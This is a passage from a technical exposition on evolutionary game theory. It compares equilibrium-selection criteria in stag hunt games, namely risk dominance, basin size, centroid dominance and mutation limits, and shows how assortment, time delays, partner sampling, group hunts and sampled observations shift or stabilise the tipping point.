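$$x' = x(1-x)\,[a_1y-a_2(1-y)] , \qquad y' = y(1-y)\,[b_1x-b_2(1-x)] .$$

Stag-stag is risk dominant if a₁b₁ > a₂b₂. Multiplying both of the valley's losses by ten does not change whether this inequality holds, but it makes the valley adjust ten times as fast, which moves the boundary between the basins.

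Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection* (2012), gives an example that we can write in terms of the losses from deviating alone. A hill hunter loses 4 by deviating from stag-stag and 6 by deviating from hare-hare, so hill hunters prefer stag if more than 60 per cent of the valley hunts it. A valley hunter loses 3.5 and 1.5 respectively, so valley hunters prefer stag if more than 30 per cent of the hill hunts it. Stag-stag is risk dominant because the product of its losses, 4 × 3.5 = 14, exceeds the product for hare-hare, 6 × 1.5 = 9.

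If both villages start with half their hunters on stag, the hill moves towards hare and the valley towards stag. The outcome depends on whether the valley passes 60 per cent before the hill falls below 30. The hill is still at about 44 per cent when the valley reaches 60, so from then on both move to stag. If the valley's losses are only 0.7 and 0.3, stag-stag is still risk dominant, since 2.8 > 1.8. But the valley now moves so slowly that it has reached only about 52 per cent when the hill falls to 30, and both villages end at hare.

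Zhang and Hofbauer (2015), in *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games*, call an equilibrium centroid dominant if the population reaches it from this half-and-half start, and basin dominant if it has the largest basin. They prove that an equilibrium that is both risk dominant and centroid dominant must be basin dominant, and that a basin-dominant equilibrium must be risk dominant, centroid dominant or both. When the risk-dominant and centroid-dominant equilibria differ, the theorem does not determine which has the larger basin. Zhang's simulations suggest that the centroid-dominant one usually does. In the example, stag has the larger basin when the valley's losses are 3.5 and 1.5, and hare does when they are 0.7 and 0.3.

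All three criteria agree whenever the two sides have equal stakes (a₁ + a₂ = b₁ + b₂), as in every symmetric stag hunt played between two populations. But if the valley's stakes are tiny compared with the hill's, the valley's share of stag hunters hardly moves while the hill adjusts to it. Stag then has the larger basin exactly when the hill's threshold is below 1/2, and the valley's payoffs have no effect.

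### Removing mutation gradually

Hofbauer, in *Equilibrium Selection*, a set of lecture slides, describes another way to choose between the equilibria with the replicator equation. Suppose some hunters switch actions at random, which adds ε(1 − 2x) to the hill's equation and ε(1 − 2y) to the valley's. When ε is very large, the only rest point is half stag and half hare in both villages. As ε falls to zero, this rest point moves along a path that, for almost all payoffs, ends at a single equilibrium. According to Hofbauer, stag-stag is selected if

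$$\sqrt{a_1}+\sqrt{b_1} > \sqrt{a_2}+\sqrt{b_2} .$$

To see where the square roots come from, set both rates of change to zero and eliminate ε. Writing X = x/(1 − x) and Y = y/(1 − y) for the odds of stag on the hill and in the valley, the result is

$$a_1Y+\frac{a_2}{Y}-a_1-a_2 \;=\; b_1X+\frac{b_2}{X}-b_1-b_2 .$$

Both sides are zero at the start, when the odds are 1. The left side has a minimum of −(√a₁ − √a₂)², and the right side has a minimum of −(√b₁ − √b₂)².

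Suppose the hill loses 9 and the valley loses 1 by leaving stag-stag, and each loses 3.5 by leaving hare-hare. At even odds the hill prefers stag and the valley prefers hare. As ε falls from a high value, the hill's share of stag rises and the valley's falls, and both sides of the equation become negative. The right side reaches its lowest possible value first, because that value is about −0.76, while the left side's is about −1.28. The hill's share keeps rising, which now makes the right side increase. The left side has to increase with it, so the valley's share starts to rise too. Both villages end at stag.

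Hare is risk dominant in this game because 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25 exceeds 9 × 1 = 9, but the square-root rule selects stag because √9 + √1 = 4 exceeds 2√3.5 ≈ 3.74.

When the villages prefer different actions at even odds, each of these rules measures how strongly each village prefers its action and selects the more strongly preferred one. The table applies the rules to this game. Its formulas are for the hill, and the valley formulas use b₁ and b₂ in place of a₁ and a₂. The centroid row restates Zhang's condition in terms of deviation losses.

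| Rule | Strength of the hill's pull | Hill, towards stag | Valley, towards hare | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk dominance | ratio of the larger loss to the smaller | 2.57 | 3.50 | Hare |
| Centroid dominance | a₁ ln a₁ + a₂ ln a₂ − (a₁ + a₂) ln((a₁ + a₂)/2) | 1.25 | 0.74 | Stag |
| Gradual removal of mutation | (√a₁ − √a₂)² | 1.28 | 0.76 | Stag |

Stag also has the larger basin, about 54 per cent of the square by numerical integration. Risk dominance favours hare because it uses only the ratio of each village's losses, so the hill's higher stakes get no extra weight. Doubling the valley's payoffs changes both lower rows to hare and leaves the top row unchanged.

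Whether a rule should depend on the size of the payoffs depends on what the payoffs represent. If they are utilities, their units are arbitrary, and the square-root rule violates Harsanyi and Selten's requirement that equilibria be ranked the same way in games with the same best replies. If they are rates of reproduction, or money that people compare when deciding whom to copy, doubling them doubles the speed of adjustment. The sizes of the basins are then meaningful, but there is no reason to expect the risk-dominant equilibrium to have the larger one.

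The result also holds for quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced to explain experimental data. It describes players who choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. As their errors shrink to zero, play follows a path from the half-and-half state to one equilibrium. *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (Zhang and Hofbauer, 2016) shows that this path need not lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium, and that the square-root rule is exact for one form of error. In his thesis, Zhang compares six forms and finds that the choice of form rarely changes which equilibrium the path reaches. In symmetric stag hunts, the path always reaches the risk-dominant one.

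### Three hunters

With three hunters the two criteria can disagree even in a symmetric game with one population. Bukowski and Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games*, describe such games with three numbers. Hunting stag pays a more than hunting hare if both of the other hunters hunt stag, b less if only one of them does, and c less if neither does. If a share x of the population hunts stag, the expected advantage of stag is

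$$ax^2-2bx(1-x)-c(1-x)^2 .$$

In their example a = 4, b = 1 and c = 3, so the advantage is 3x² + 4x − 3, which is zero at x ≈ 0.535. Hare therefore has the larger basin, about 53.5 per cent of the line.

Stag is nevertheless risk dominant under Harsanyi and Selten's full definition, which uses an outside observer's forecast. A hunter who thinks the other two will both hunt stag with probability z, and otherwise both hunt hare, prefers stag if 4z > 3(1 − z), that is, if z > 3/7. The observer treats every z as equally likely and so predicts that each hunter will choose stag with probability 4/7. Each hunter then expects the other two to choose stag independently with this probability. Since 4/7 ≈ 0.571 is above the threshold of 0.535, they all hunt stag.

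Risk dominance thus depends on whether this forecast is above the threshold, while the comparison of basins depends on whether 1/2 is. With two hunters, the forecast is 1 − x*, which is above x* exactly when 1/2 is, so the two criteria agree. With three, the forecast is a/(a + c), which does not depend on b, but the threshold does.

If a = 4 and b = 1, the two criteria disagree for every c between 2 and about 3.34. Bukowski and Miękisz prove that when b is positive, stag is risk dominant whenever it has the larger basin, though it can be risk dominant without having the larger basin. In the hunt from the second section, where a stag is worth 1 to each hunter and needs the whole group, the criteria disagree for three hunters if a hare is worth between 0.25 and 0.38.

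### More than two actions

*Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (2026) gives a sufficient condition, calculated from the payoffs, for two populations to converge to a particular equilibrium. The condition identifies the equilibrium's whole basin of attraction when there are two actions, but generally only part of it when there are three or more.

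Comparing the actions in pairs is not enough to predict the size of their basins either. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) describes populations in which one strategy takes over from any mixture with either of its two rivals alone, yet has a small basin when both rivals are present.

The learning rule also starts to matter. Golman and Page construct a game with a parameter N that can be arbitrarily large. In the payoff matrix, the rows are a player's own action and the columns are the other player's.

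| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | −N | −1/N |
| Action 2 | 2 − N³ | 2 | 2 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The population is stable when everyone chooses action 1 and also when everyone chooses action 2. With N = 5 and a third of the population on each action, the expected payoffs are about −1.4 for action 1, −39.7 for action 2 and 0 for action 3.

- **Best-response dynamics.** Everyone who revises switches to action 3, and the shares of the other two shrink in proportion. Action 2 does badly only because it meets action 1. Once fewer than 1.6 per cent of the population choose action 1, action 2 is the best reply and takes over.
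- **Replicator dynamics.** The average payoff is about −13.7, so action 1 is doing much better than average and grows. Action 2 nearly disappears, and with it the main threat to action 1, which takes over.

Golman and Page prove that as N grows, the share of starting states from which replicator and best-response dynamics lead to the same equilibrium falls to zero. Their argument implies that the two rules disagree for at least 96 per cent of starting states when N = 100. Risk dominance does not depend on the learning rule, so it cannot predict both outcomes. If actions 1 and 2 were the only ones available, action 1 would be risk dominant for any N of 2 or more, but in the full game best-response dynamics take almost every population to action 2.

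They concede that few real situations have these payoffs and offer a stag hunt with four actions that is easier to interpret. Hare always yields 2. Stag yields N + 1 against another stag hunter and 1 otherwise. The other two actions are naive cooperation, which yields 0 except against a predator, and predation, which takes N² from a naive cooperator.

With only stag and hare, the stag threshold would be 1/N, so for N = 100 stag would be worthwhile if 1 per cent of the population hunted it. But under best-response dynamics, the naive cooperators make predation the best reply at first, so stag hunters switch to predation. By the time the naive cooperators are nearly gone, too few stag hunters remain and hare is the best reply. Under replicator dynamics, stag grows as long as its payoff is above average, and stag hunters do not all switch to predation. As N grows, almost every population goes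 to hare under best-response dynamics and to stag under replicator dynamics.

In Golman and Page's *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt Games With Multiple Actions* (2009), hunters choose between two kinds of stag, each of which pays 1 plus 5 times the share of the population hunting it, and a hare that always pays 3. Under best-response dynamics, everyone ends up hunting hare if neither kind of stag starts above 40 per cent, which is the case in 32 per cent of starting states. Suppose 39 per cent hunt the first kind of stag, 10 per cent the second and 51 per cent hare. Hare pays slightly more than the first kind of stag, 3 against 2.95, so everyone moves to hare under best-response dynamics. Under replicator dynamics, the shares hunting hare and the first kind of stag both grow, because both pay more than the average of 2.83. The first kind of stag soon passes 40 per cent, and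 the population converges on hunting it. Golman and Page prove that in games of this type, replicator dynamics lead to a cooperative equilibrium wherever best-response dynamics do, but not the reverse.

People in a population may also learn in different ways. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* combines replicator dynamics with a rule of imitating the best performer, and shows that in some coordination games, adding a small amount of a second rule changes which equilibrium the population reaches.

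### Scoring actions by log probabilities

Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, keep the replicator equation but change what it responds to. They model a player who plans by treating each action as a hypothesis about the opponent, with the payoffs as the number of times the hypothesis predicts each of the opponent's actions. If the opponent hunts stag with probability y, the score for stag is R ln y + S ln(1 − y) and the score for hare is T ln y + P ln(1 − y). The scores are equal when

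$$y^{R-T} = (1-y)^{P-S} .$$

In a stag hunt with R = 5, S = 0 and T = P = 3, stag spreads under ordinary payoffs only if more than 0.60 of the population plays it. With logarithmic scores this threshold falls to about 0.43, so stag has the larger basin of attraction. Hare remains risk dominant because risk dominance depends on the payoff table, which has not changed.

The same reversal happens in every stag hunt with unequal deviation losses. At even odds, an action's score is its total payoff times the logarithm of 1/2. This logarithm is negative, so the risk-dominant action, which has the larger total payoff, gets the lower score. The threshold therefore moves to the other side of 1/2, falling from 0.67 to 0.38 in the running game and rising from 0.25 to 0.68 in the easy game.

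A larger payoff counts against an action in these scores, so they do not describe people who pursue their payoffs. As a result, the same dynamics lead to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and to mutual defection in the harmony game, where cooperating is always better. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also leave out a constant that the standard formula for the probability of a set of counts includes, and they note that restoring it would move the threshold. In their example, the threshold would rise to about 0.71, and hare would have the larger basin again.

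### What the size of a basin measures

A basin's size is the probability of reaching its equilibrium only if every starting state is equally likely. Panageas and Piliouras use this uniform distribution because they want to assume nothing about the players' initial beliefs, and they point out that their method works with any other distribution. But a uniform distribution is itself an assumption, and in the running game with one population, the probability of reaching each equilibrium depends heavily on it.

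| How likely each starting share x of stag hunters is | Probability of ending at hare |
|---|---|
| All equally likely | 2/3 |
| In proportion to x | 4/9 |
| In proportion to 1 − x | 8/9 |
| 100 hunters each toss a fair coin | More than 99.9% |

The last row shows why a centroid-dominant equilibrium can be a better prediction than one with a large basin. If many people choose at random and independently, about half of them choose each action, so only the basin that contains the half-and-half state matters. But if 90 per cent of the population already hunts stag by custom, the population will stay with stag even though hare's basin is twice as large.

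Payoff levels, which don't affect replicator dynamics, also matter when basin sizes are used as probabilities. Panageas and Piliouras define the average price of anarchy as the payoff in the best outcome divided by the expected payoff when the starting state is random. For coordination games in which matching on one action pays 1 and matching on the other pays w, they find that this ratio is at most about 1.21. They treat the stag hunt as the case w = 2, which is the running game with 4 subtracted from R and T. For that game the ratio is 2/1.74, or about 1.15.

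The subtraction changes the payoffs but not the basins. In the running game before the subtraction, two villages with random starting shares get 5 with probability 0.2636 and 2 with probability 0.7364, an average of about 2.79, so the ratio is 5/2.79, or about 1.79. Adding 100 to both R and T would raise the ratio to about 3.6 without changing any basin.

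## When the interior equilibrium moves, disappears or becomes stable

The results so far apply to hunters who meet at random in pairs, receive their payoffs immediately and respond to the true share of stag hunters. Real populations can break each of these assumptions. If hunters tend to meet their own type, receive their payoffs after a delay or copy the people they have just hunted with, the stag threshold moves and may disappear, but it remains unstable wherever it exists. Stable mixtures of stag and hare can appear when a hunt needs only some members of a larger group, or when some hunters estimate the share of stag hunters from a few observations.

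### Meeting one's own type

In a well-mixed population, a stag hunter is no more likely than a hare hunter to meet another stag hunter. He is more likely to if people hunt with relatives or choose partners who resemble them. Cooney, Allen and Veller (2015), in *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process*, use a simple rule for this that the biologist Alan Grafen introduced in 1979. With probability r a hunter meets someone of his own type, and otherwise he meets a random member of the population. The expected payoffs become

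$$u_S = rR+(1-r)\,[xR+(1-x)S] , \qquad u_H = rP+(1-r)\,[xT+(1-x)P] .$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$u_S-u_H = r(R-P)+(1-r)\,[(R-S-T+P)\,x-(P-S)] .$$

The last term is the old advantage of stag, scaled down because random meetings are now rarer. The term r(R − P) is new. It is positive in every stag hunt, because two stag hunters do better than two hare hunters. Setting the difference to zero gives the new threshold:

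$$x_r = x^*-\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{R-P}{R-S-T+P} .$$

In the running game, R − P and R − S − T + P are both 3, so the threshold is 2/3 − r/(1 − r), which is 1/3 at r = 0.25. When one third of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter meets another stag hunter half the time and a hare hunter meets one a quarter of the time, so both have an expected payoff of 2.5.

The threshold reaches zero at r = 0.4. A rare stag hunter then earns 5 in 40 per cent of his meetings and nothing in the rest, an average of 2, the same as hare hunters earn among themselves. For larger r, stag spreads from any positive share, so all-hare is no longer stable. In general, the threshold reaches zero at r = (P − S)/(R − S), which is 0.2 in the easy game. Ilan Eshel and Luigi Cavalli-Sforza showed in 1982 that enough assortment makes cooperation the only ESS in a broad class of cooperative dilemmas.

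As long as the threshold exists, it is a tipping point, because u_S − u_H still rises with x. Its position determines which basin is larger. In the running game, stag has the larger basin once r exceeds 1/7, although hare is still risk dominant in the payoff table. Cooney and colleagues' formula for finite populations gives the same value, above which a single stag hunter among hare hunters is more likely to take over than a single hare hunter among stag hunters.

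With assortment, payoff dominance also affects the dynamics. Subtracting 4 from R and T leaves the motion of a well-mixed population unchanged, but it makes hare-hare the better equilibrium, with R − P = −1. Assortment then helps hare, raising the threshold from 2/3 to about 0.78 at r = 0.25 and to 1 at r = 0.5, where hare takes over. The subtracted payoffs no longer cancel because a player's own action now affects whom he meets.

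Cooney and colleagues prove that more assortment increases the advantage of stag at every share x if every hunter does at least as well meeting a stag hunter as meeting a hare hunter (R ≥ S and T ≥ P). If hare hunters do better with each other than with stag hunters (T < P), assortment can reduce the advantage of stag when nearly everyone hunts it, because the few hare hunters meet each other more often.

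The same rule also changes the other games. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section (3, 1, 4, 2), the advantage of cooperating is 2r − 1 at every x, so cooperators take over once r exceeds 1/2. In the hawk-dove example, the share of cooperators in the stable mixture rises from 1/2 as r increases, until everyone cooperates at r = 1/3.

All these results assume that r stays the same however rare a type becomes. That is plausible in an example Cooney and colleagues work out, where the population lives in nests with little migration between them, so most nest-mates are of the same type. If stag hunters had to search for each other instead, r would probably fall as they became rarer, and all-hare could remain stable.

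### Payoffs that arrive late

In the replicator equation, payoffs take effect immediately, but offspring take time to grow up. Miękisz and Bodnar (2021), in *Evolution of populations with strategy-dependent time delays*, let this time depend on the parents' strategy. Adults die at rate 1, so time is measured in average adult lifetimes. Offspring of stag hunters join the population after a delay τ_S and offspring of hare hunters after a delay τ_H.

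If the population grows at rate λ, today's new stag hunters come from a parent generation that was smaller than the present one by a factor of $e^{-\lambda\tau_S}$. The delay therefore works like a discount on the payoff, and at an interior equilibrium the discounted payoffs are equal:

$$u_S\,e^{-\lambda\tau_S} = u_H\,e^{-\lambda\tau_H} .$$

If both delays are the same, the discounts cancel and the threshold stays at x*. Otherwise it moves.

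Miękisz and Bodnar's main example has R = 5, S = 0 and T = P = 3, with a threshold of 0.6 without delay. Suppose only stag hunters' offspring are delayed, by a time τ. The number of hare hunters grows at rate 3 − 1 = 2, so at an interior equilibrium the whole population must grow at that rate. The equilibrium condition is $5x\,e^{-2\tau} = 3$, which gives a threshold of $0.6\,e^{2\tau}$. The threshold reaches 1 when τ is about 0.255, roughly a quarter of an adult life. At longer delays, hare hunting takes over from every starting state that includes hare hunters.

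With general payoffs the equation for the threshold usually has no simple solution, which led to two simpler models. Miękisz, Mohamadichamgavi and Vardanyan (2023), in *Small time delay approximation in replicator dynamics*, expand the equations for short delays and keep only the leading terms. For a game where two stag hunters get s, a lone one gets 0 and a hare is always worth h, their threshold is

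$$\bar x = \frac{h(1+\tau_H)}{s+hs(\tau_H-\tau_S)+s\tau_S} .$$

*Compartment model of strategy-dependent time delays in replicator dynamics* (Fic, Bastian and colleagues, 2024) instead puts the young in a "kindergarten", which they leave at a constant rate. Some therefore mature sooner than others, and τ is the average waiting time. This gives an exact formula without assuming short delays. The table compares the models for the same game when only stag is delayed.

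| Model | Threshold | Threshold at τ = 0.1 | Delay at which hare takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay (Miękisz and Bodnar) | 0.6 e^(2τ) | 0.73 | 0.255 |
| Short-delay approximation (Miękisz and colleagues) | 0.6/(1 − 2τ) | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| Kindergarten (Fic and colleagues) | 0.6(1 + 2τ) | 0.72 | 0.333 |

The formulas agree to first order in τ, so they give similar thresholds for short delays, but the critical delay is long enough for the difference to matter. Stag survives a longer average delay in the kindergarten model because, in a growing population, the gain from offspring that mature early outweighs the loss from those that mature late.

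The running game is more sensitive. With hare undelayed, its threshold solves

$$5x\,e^{-(1+2x)\tau} = 2+2x .$$

A delay of 0.05 moves the threshold from 0.67 to about 0.84, and at 0.074 it reaches 1. The critical value comes from a single hare hunter among stag hunters. He is paid T at once and the others get R late, so he does equally well when $R\,e^{-(T-1)\tau} = T$, or

$$\tau = \frac{\ln(R/T)}{T-1} .$$

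In the running game, T is 4 instead of 3. This brings hare's payoff closer to stag's and makes the population grow faster, which increases the loss from waiting.

A delay for hare shrinks hare's basin but cannot remove it. As τ_H grows without limit, the threshold in both games falls to 0.2, the share at which stag hunters earn 1 and just replace themselves. For the version with T = P, Fic and colleagues prove that all-hare is always stable, while a long enough delay for stag destabilises all-stag. The asymmetry arises because a lone stag hunter earns S = 0, which is too little for stag to spread however long the delay for hare.

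When both delays are positive, the threshold depends on both, not just on the difference between them. If hare's delay is twice stag's and both grow very long, the threshold in Miękisz and Bodnar's example falls to about 0.35. If stag's delay is twice hare's, the threshold rises and disappears.

Delays can also turn other games into stag hunts. Miękisz and Bodnar find that the prisoner's dilemma gains an unstable interior equilibrium if defectors' offspring take sufficiently longer to arrive than cooperators'. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, this happens when only defection is delayed, by more than about 0.144. All-cooperate is then stable, because a defector's payoff of 4 arrives too late to beat the cooperators' 3, and all-defect remains stable too.

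The effect of a delay depends on what is delayed. In an earlier model that Miękisz and Bodnar describe, people imitate the action that had the higher payoff some time ago. This delay does not move the equilibrium, but if it is long enough, the stable mixture in a game like hawk-dove becomes unstable and the shares of the two actions oscillate. There are no oscillations in the models where births are delayed by the same amount for both actions.

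### Copying the person you hunted with

In Fontanari's derivation of the replicator equation, a hunter plays one person and compares his payoff with another person's. People often compare themselves with the person they have just dealt with. Hauert and Miękisz (2018) work out what difference this makes in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*. In their model, each individual plays k games and always compares himself with one of his k partners. The other k − 1 partners are random.

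When a stag hunter and a hare hunter compare payoffs, they have therefore also played each other, and that game gave S to one and T to the other. The average difference between their payoffs is

$$\frac{(k-1)(u_S-u_H)+S-T}{k} .$$

Setting this to zero gives the threshold for k ≥ 2:

$$x_k = x^*+\frac{1}{k-1}\cdot\frac{T-S}{R-S-T+P} .$$

In the running game, the threshold with k partners is 2/3 + 4/(3(k − 1)). This is about 0.78 with 13 partners, about 0.83 with 9, and 1 with 5, so with 5 partners stag has no basin of attraction. In general, stag's basin vanishes when k ≤ 1 + (T − S)/(R − T). For a stag worth 1 and a hare always worth a, Hauert and Miękisz write this condition as k(1 − a) ≤ 1.

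If k = 1, the only game is against the competitor, and only the difference between their payoffs matters. A hare hunter always earns more than a stag hunter in that game, so hare takes over regardless of the rewards for hunting stag together.

The effect can change which strategy has the larger basin. In the easy game, stag is risk dominant and its threshold is 1/4, but with two partners the threshold rises to 3/4 and hare has the larger basin. With three partners the basins are equal.

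Here too, the payoffs that cancelled in a well-mixed population matter. Subtracting 4 from R and T in the running game makes T equal to S, so neither competitor gains an advantage from the game between them, and the threshold stays at 2/3 for every k above 1. The effect of this game fades as k grows, because one game among many hardly changes the average, and x_k approaches x*.

Hauert and Miękisz point out that models of spatial populations usually include this effect, because neighbours both play and copy each other. Comparing such a model with the ordinary replicator equation therefore mixes the effect of having neighbours with the effect of playing one's competitor. In hawk-dove, this can reverse the conclusion. For some payoffs, a lattice has fewer cooperators than the ordinary equation predicts, but more than it predicts when games between competitors are included.

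### Three in a boat, two must row

In all the cases above, the interior equilibrium is unstable if it exists. Larger groups can behave differently. Suppose three people can hunt and catching a stag takes only two. If at least two hunt, all three get a benefit b, including anyone who stayed behind. Each hunter bears a cost c, whether or not the hunt succeeds.

What a person gains by hunting depends on the other two:

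- If neither hunts, he pays c for nothing and gains −c.
- If one hunts, his help makes the difference and he gains b − c.
- If both hunt, the stag is already caught and he gains −c.

If a share x of the population hunts, exactly one of the other two does so with probability 2x(1 − x). The expected gain from hunting is therefore

$$g(x) = 2x(1-x)\,b-c ,$$

and it is zero when x(1 − x) = c/(2b). With c/b = 0.32, the right side is 0.16, and the solutions are x = 0.2 and x = 0.8.

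The replicator equation is x′ = x(1 − x)g(x), so the sign of g gives the direction of change. Below 0.2 the gain is negative, because there is rarely a second hunter, and hunting dies out. Between 0.2 and 0.8 it is positive and hunting spreads. Above 0.8 it is negative again, because a third hunter is usually unnecessary. The lower equilibrium is a tipping point like the one in the running game, and the upper one is asymptotically stable, so a population that starts anywhere above 0.2 ends at 0.8.

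With b = 1, everyone's expected payoff at the stable mixture is 0.64. A hunter gets the stag with probability 0.96 but loses 0.32 by hunting, while someone who stays home loses nothing and gets it with probability 0.64. If everyone always hunted, each would get 0.68, but that state is unstable because anyone who stayed home while the others hunted would get 1.

The two equilibria approach each other as the cost rises. They meet at x = 1/2 when c/b = 1/2, and above that cost hunting dies out from every starting state.

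### Why the proof for two players still holds

The proof that the mixed equilibrium is unstable relied on u_S − u_H being linear in x. A line crosses zero at most once, and in a stag hunt it crosses from negative to positive. With three players, u_S − u_H is a curve that can cross zero twice. The second crossing is from positive to negative, so the equilibrium there is stable.

Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, give a rule for groups of any size. It uses the list d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on, where each entry is what a player gains from choosing stag over hare when none, one, two or more of the others hunt stag. The number of interior equilibria equals the number of sign changes along this list, ignoring zeros, or is smaller by an even number. A point where the expected gain touches zero without crossing it counts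 as two equilibria. If the sign changes only once, there is exactly one interior equilibrium, which is unstable if the change is from minus to plus and stable if it is from plus to minus.

With two players the list has two entries, S − P and R − T. Their signs are minus, plus in a stag hunt and plus, minus in hawk-dove. The three-person hunt has the signs minus, plus, minus. It resembles a stag hunt when few people hunt and hawk-dove when many do, so it violates the condition R > T, that hunting is better than not hunting when the others hunt.

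Echenique and Edlin's theorem on strategic complementarities does not apply here. It requires the gain from hunting to increase as more of the others hunt, but in this game the gain falls from b − c to −c when the last of the others joins the hunt.

Small changes in the rules of the hunt change the signs. The table shows several versions for three people with b = 1 and c = 0.32. In the four versions with a single sign change, the signs alone determine the number and stability of the equilibria, by the rule of Peña and colleagues. The version where two hunters are needed and every hunter incurs c has two sign changes, so the number of equilibria also depends on the maximum gain. This maximum is positive (0.18, at x = 1/2), so there are two equilibria, and the upper one is stable. In every version, setting the gain to zero gives the positions of the equilibria.

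| Hunters needed | Who pays the cost | Gain with 0, 1 and 2 other hunters | Interior equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every hunter | 0.68, −0.32, −0.32 | 0.43 stable |
| 2 | Every hunter | −0.32, 0.68, −0.32 | 0.2 unstable, 0.8 stable |
| 2 | Hunters, only if the hunt succeeds | 0, 0.68, −0.32 | 0.81 stable |
| 2 | Hunters, only if the hunt fails | −0.32, 1, 0 | 0.14 unstable |
| 3 | Every hunter | −0.32, −0.32, 0.68 | 0.57 unstable |

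Refunding the cost of a failed hunt removes the tipping point, so hunting spreads from any positive share of hunters, but players still have an incentive to stay at home while others hunt. Refunding the cost of a successful hunt removes that incentive, and hunting spreads to everyone once the share of hunters exceeds 0.14.

The last row extends the two-player stag hunt to larger groups. When the stag needs everyone, the only possible sign pattern is a minus followed by a plus, and Peña and colleagues show that the two-player pattern holds for any group size. The threshold rises with group size, because hunting has the higher payoff only if the probability that all the others hunt exceeds c/b. With c/b = 0.32, the threshold is 0.57 for three hunters and about 0.88 for ten.

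The stability of the mixture at 0.8 also depends on the three rowers having no distinct roles. If the rowers for each seat came from a separate population, no mixture could be asymptotically stable under the replicator equation. Klaus Ritzberger and Jörgen Weibull proved this in 1995 for any number of populations. Likewise, the mixture in hawk-dove is asymptotically stable with one population but not with two.

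### Larger groups and bigger stags

A fixed benefit b does not suit every hunt, because more hunters may catch more. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2009) cites the example of lionesses in Etosha National Park, Namibia. Two lionesses attack the prey from the sides and drive it towards one or two others that are waiting. The method fails with two lionesses, works with three and works better with four.

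In their model a group of N people needs at least M hunters. Each hunter pays c. If k people hunt and k is at least M, everyone in the group gets kFc/N, where F is the factor by which the hunt multiplies the hunters' contributions. If fewer than M hunt, nobody gets anything.

One more hunter therefore changes his own return in two ways. If M or more others already hunt, he adds Fc/N to it. If exactly M − 1 do, he makes the hunt possible and gets MFc/N. His expected gain is

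$$g(x) = c\left[\frac{F}{N}A(x)-1\right] ,$$

where A(x) is the probability that at least M of the others hunt plus M times the probability that exactly M − 1 do. Pacheco and colleagues prove that for 1 < M < N, A(x) rises from 0 to a peak at x = M/N and then falls to 1. The peak is above 1, and this shape determines all the possible outcomes. The numbers in the table are for groups of ten that need five hunters, a case they also simulate.

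| Size of the return | Group of ten, five needed | Interior equilibria | Where the population goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| F too small for g to reach zero | F below 5.78 | None | All hare |
| F larger, but below N | F = 8 | 0.35 unstable, 0.71 stable | All hare below 0.35, otherwise 71 per cent stag |
| F above N | F = 12 | 0.28 unstable | All hare below 0.28, otherwise all stag |

When everyone else hunts, the last person to join gives up c and adds Fc/N to his own return. If F is greater than N, he gains by joining, and the game is a coordination game with one tipping point. If F is less than N, he does better by letting the others hunt, and the population settles at a mixture of hunters and non-hunters.

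Whenever there is an interior equilibrium, the lowest one is unstable, so a small enough share of stag hunters in a population of hare hunters always dies out. Raising the return from the stag lowers this tipping point but never to zero, because a group with fewer than M stag hunters catches nothing, however valuable the stag is.

These results apply to groups drawn at random from a very large population. If the population is about the same size as the group, Pacheco and colleagues find that selection can favour hare whatever share of the population hunts stag, even when F is larger than N.

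### Learners who have seen only a few others

The other way to get a stable mixture is to keep the two-player game and change what people know. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2025), in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, study a large population in which people leave at a constant rate and newcomers replace them. Each newcomer observes the actions of k random people, assumes they are representative, chooses the action that does best against them and keeps it until he leaves.

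In the running game a newcomer hunts stag if more than two thirds of his sample did. What happens when everyone has the same sample size depends on how large it is:

- With one observation, every newcomer copies the person he saw, and on average the shares never change.
- With two, he hunts stag only if both people he saw did, which has probability x². This is less than x, so hare takes over from any mixed starting state.
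- With four, he hunts stag only if at least three people did. The population then has a tipping point at about 77 per cent stag hunters, instead of 67.

Arigapudi and colleagues prove that if all samples have the same size and contain more than one observation, there is at most one interior equilibrium, and it is unstable.

Now suppose that 55 per cent of newcomers see two people and the other 45 per cent know the true share of stag hunters. When x is above 2/3, all the well-informed newcomers hunt stag, and so does a share x² of the others. The share of stag hunters then changes at the rate

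$$x' = 0.55x^2+0.45-x = 0.55\,(1-x)\left(\tfrac{9}{11}-x\right) .$$

The share of stag hunters rises when it is between 2/3 and 9/11 and falls when it is between 9/11 and 1, so from any starting point above 2/3 the population settles at 9/11, or about 82 per cent stag hunters. Below 2/3 the well-informed newcomers hunt hare as well, and the population goes to all-hare.

All-stag is no longer stable. When a few hare hunters appear, a newcomer who sees two people is almost twice as likely to notice a hare hunter as one who sees a single person, and one sighting is enough to make him hunt hare. More than half the newcomers react this way, so hare hunting spreads at first. It stops at 18 per cent because the well-informed newcomers keep hunting stag.

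At this state, about 30 per cent of pairs fail to match. The payoff is 4.09 for stag and 3.64 for hare, so the one-third of poorly informed newcomers who choose hare would do better with stag. The state is therefore not a Nash equilibrium. The game's mixed equilibrium, at 2/3, is still a tipping point between this state and all-hare.

Whether an equilibrium is stable depends on how strongly newcomers react to a change in the population. The curve that relates the share of newcomers who choose an action to the share of the population already choosing it runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so its average slope is 1. If the slope at an equilibrium is above 1, a small rise in the population's share produces a larger rise in the newcomers' share and the deviation grows, while a slope below 1 makes the deviation shrink.

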